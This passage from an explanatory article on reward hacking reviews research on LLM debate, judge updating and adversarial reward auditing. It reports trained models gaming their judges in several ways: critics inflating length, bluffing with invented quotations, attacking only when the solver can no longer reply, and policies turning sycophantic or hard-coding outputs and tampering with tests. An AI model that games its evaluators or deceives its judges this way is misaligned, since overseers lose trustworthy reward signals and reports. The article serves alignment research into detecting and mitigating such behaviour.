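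The researchers consider it more important that accuracy in debate levelled off near its peak instead of declining, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The judge's verdicts also continued to agree with the answer key about as well as before.

To see whether the players were still improving, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from 5% earlier and 5% later in the training run. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. Matches between versions this close together can only measure what Miconi and Channon call local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, and a slow cycle would also produce that. The answer key is better evidence that the improvement was real, since accuracy rose while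 Alice was improving and levelled off at about the same time. Kenton and colleagues can't explain why accuracy levelled off below the result for the answer key. One possibility is that the players settled into a mediocre stable state.

Bob's default prompt told it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training Bob often did confirm them, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, and it behaved the same way when prompted to make the strongest case against Alice. The reward also overrode Alice's prompt. When Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training still brought accuracy back to nearly its usual peak. The trained Bob pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, which convinced the judge. It also quibbled over wording, such as whether a number should be real or complex, but this rarely won a majority of votes.

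### The critic can game the judge too

These results depended on a word limit for Bob. In preliminary runs without the limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost every prompt, because the judge favoured long text. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in such runs. This looks like disengagement, because if Alice loses nearly every vote whatever the answer, Alice's reward hardly differs between right and wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debate with current models leads to hacking of the judge by default, unless the designers restrict the players.

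They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for going over. This handicaps the stronger side, as does Cartlidge's remedy for disengagement, "reduced virulence", which penalizes parasites that win too completely. But a word limit may not leave Bob enough room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, Bob still used bold type and capitals and told the judge that solutions contained catastrophic flaws.

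In other preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used a frozen critic or allowed draws, and neither version did better than Alice alone. They conclude that Bob has to train together with Alice. But they cite Gould and colleagues, who used best-of-n selection as a stand-in for training and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, while optimizing the critic added little. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the untrained policy already writes. A fixed critic may be good enough for those answers but fail once a long training run has led the policy to write different kinds.

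Kenton and colleagues also tried debate with their weakened judge, adding a version in which Alice replies to Bob's critique. The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable with the reply, less so with only a critique, and least so with Alice alone, and accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and the reply produced a policy almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and only a critique. The reply didn't help the normal judge, apparently because its verdicts were already staying reliable.

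The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy. With the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. Alice replied with capitals and accusations of her own. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it could read a reply, so a judge that can't check the work itself may do better with two unreliable advocates than with one.

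In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with their critic. Their players were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which could already solve most of the MATH problems they were given. In a run with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree in the first and attack in the second, when the solver could no longer respond.

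The solver's accuracy still rose. This can happen because training depends on differences in reward between answers to the same problem. Suppose a critic lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 40% for correct answers and from 50% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but a correct answer still gets a higher reward on average than a wrong one. The solver loses its training signal only when the two rates are equal.

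Another experiment suggests that the difficulty of convincing a frozen judge holds critics back, even when they can recognise a wrong solution. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway. Updating the judge itself would avoid this difficulty.

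### Updating the judge

Changing the judge without giving it new information doesn't help. In Zhou's self-training experiment, the grader changed along with the policy but ended up accepting about as many wrong answers as the frozen original. To keep up with a policy, an updated judge needs information about which of the policy's new answers are bad.

In iterated RLHF, people compare samples of the current policy's answers, and developers retrain the reward model on the new comparisons before continuing. By Gao and colleagues' untested formula, the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of reward models, so going from one to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. The cost of labels, however, grows with every round.

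A program can supply the information if it reliably recognises at least some correct answers. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model together, using a rule-based checker whose accepted answers are very probably correct. The paper reports less reward hacking and better overall performance, but the method depends on having such a checker, and essays have none.

Developers can also update the judge's criteria without changing its weights. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists ARCO, a system that revises the rubrics and rewards for each step of an agent's work as the policy trains. Developers can also revise the rubric for an off-the-shelf judge, but this helps only if whoever writes the new rubric has noticed the exploit.

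### Rehearsing the attack

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, search for a reward model's weaknesses before the real policy can find them. They freeze a scalar reward model and train two other models around it. The Hacker is a language model that tries to write answers with a high reward that the second model, the Auditor, takes for genuine:

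Hacker's reward = R + 0.5 × log A

Here R is the reward model's score and A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker's answers close to normal language. The Auditor is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters that takes the reward model's internal activations as input instead of the text. It learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred.

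Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good, so the method has to separate them from the exploits. It selects answers that score higher than the one people preferred and whose activations, measured relative to the rejected answer's, point in a different direction from the preferred answer's.

The training procedure guards against three coevolutionary problems. To avoid disengagement, the Auditor stops updating when it gets too far ahead of the Hacker, so that the Hacker always has something to learn. To prevent oscillation, the Hacker trains against a slowly changing average of past Auditors. To prevent forgetting, the Auditor keeps training on an archive of 1,000 old exploits that it found hard to detect. When the archive is full, new exploits replace those the Auditor now detects easily, so the archive can't crowd out current training the way a hall of fame can. Shrinking the archive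 to 250 exploits raised the final policy's cheating rate on programming tasks from 18.4% to 25.0%, while doubling the archive to 2,000 made almost no difference.

Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on R × A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. With γ = 2, an answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one at 20% keeps only 4%. (The rule assumes that R is positive, since shrinking a negative reward would help a suspicious answer.)

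The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages, except for helpfulness, which is a score. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means hard-coding the expected outputs or tampering with the tests. The method also did best with the two other models.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
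| None | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Original reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Original reward model, KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Original reward model with Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining the reward model on known exploits prevented much of the hacking, but helpfulness fell by almost nine points. The Auditor prevented more hacking with hardly any loss of helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can get around, while the Auditor acts throughout training. This is unconvincing, because the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains.

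A more likely reason is that the reward model's activations contain information that its final score leaves out. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits with high rewards, averaging 0.91 and 0.89 respectively. The Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of being genuine of 0.89, and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, which had only the text, separated them less well, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

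The final policy therefore still trains against a fixed scorer, though one that has been trained against an opponent. Beigi and colleagues expect this scorer to resist exploitation because the Hacker was trained to evade detection, unlike an ordinary policy. But the Auditor can overspecialize on the exploits it was trained on. In a separate comparison, the code-gaming rate was 61.3% without an Auditor, 19.6% with one trained on code gaming, and 48.2% with one trained on sycophancy. The Auditor also can't correct mistakes in the preference data.

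### The price of retraining

Developers can fine-tune any judge whose weights they have, as Li and colleagues did with Qwen3-30B, so the ability to retrain is less of an advantage for learned reward models than it seems. A fine-tuned judge is no longer off-the-shelf, however, and developers who can reach a judge only through a company's interface may be limited to changing the prompt or switching to a newer model. A developer with a learned reward model already has a working procedure for turning new labels into a better scorer, which matters most when the policy has moved far from the answers in the original training data.

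Labeling takes the most effort, because developers need new labels each time the policy finds a new exploit. They must keep old examples in the training data so that the scorer continues to score them correctly. Training can also take a lot of compute. Beigi and colleagues' method took about 72 hours on eight GPUs for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also requires access to the reward model's activations.

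A changing scorer also makes training progress harder to track. Cartlidge notes that in coevolution, scores from different generations aren't comparable because they come from contests with different opponents. Similarly, a reward of 0.8 means something different at step 500 than at step 100 if the reward model has changed in between. Developers then need a fixed set of labeled answers, or some other measure outside training, to know whether the policy is improving.

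Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than updating the reward model, because as the policy becomes more capable, debate uses that capability to help the judge. Retraining a reward model requires outside labels, which may become harder for people to provide as the policy's answers get harder to check. But Kenton and colleagues didn't test an updated judge, and they had to give the critic a word limit to keep it from exploiting the frozen one.
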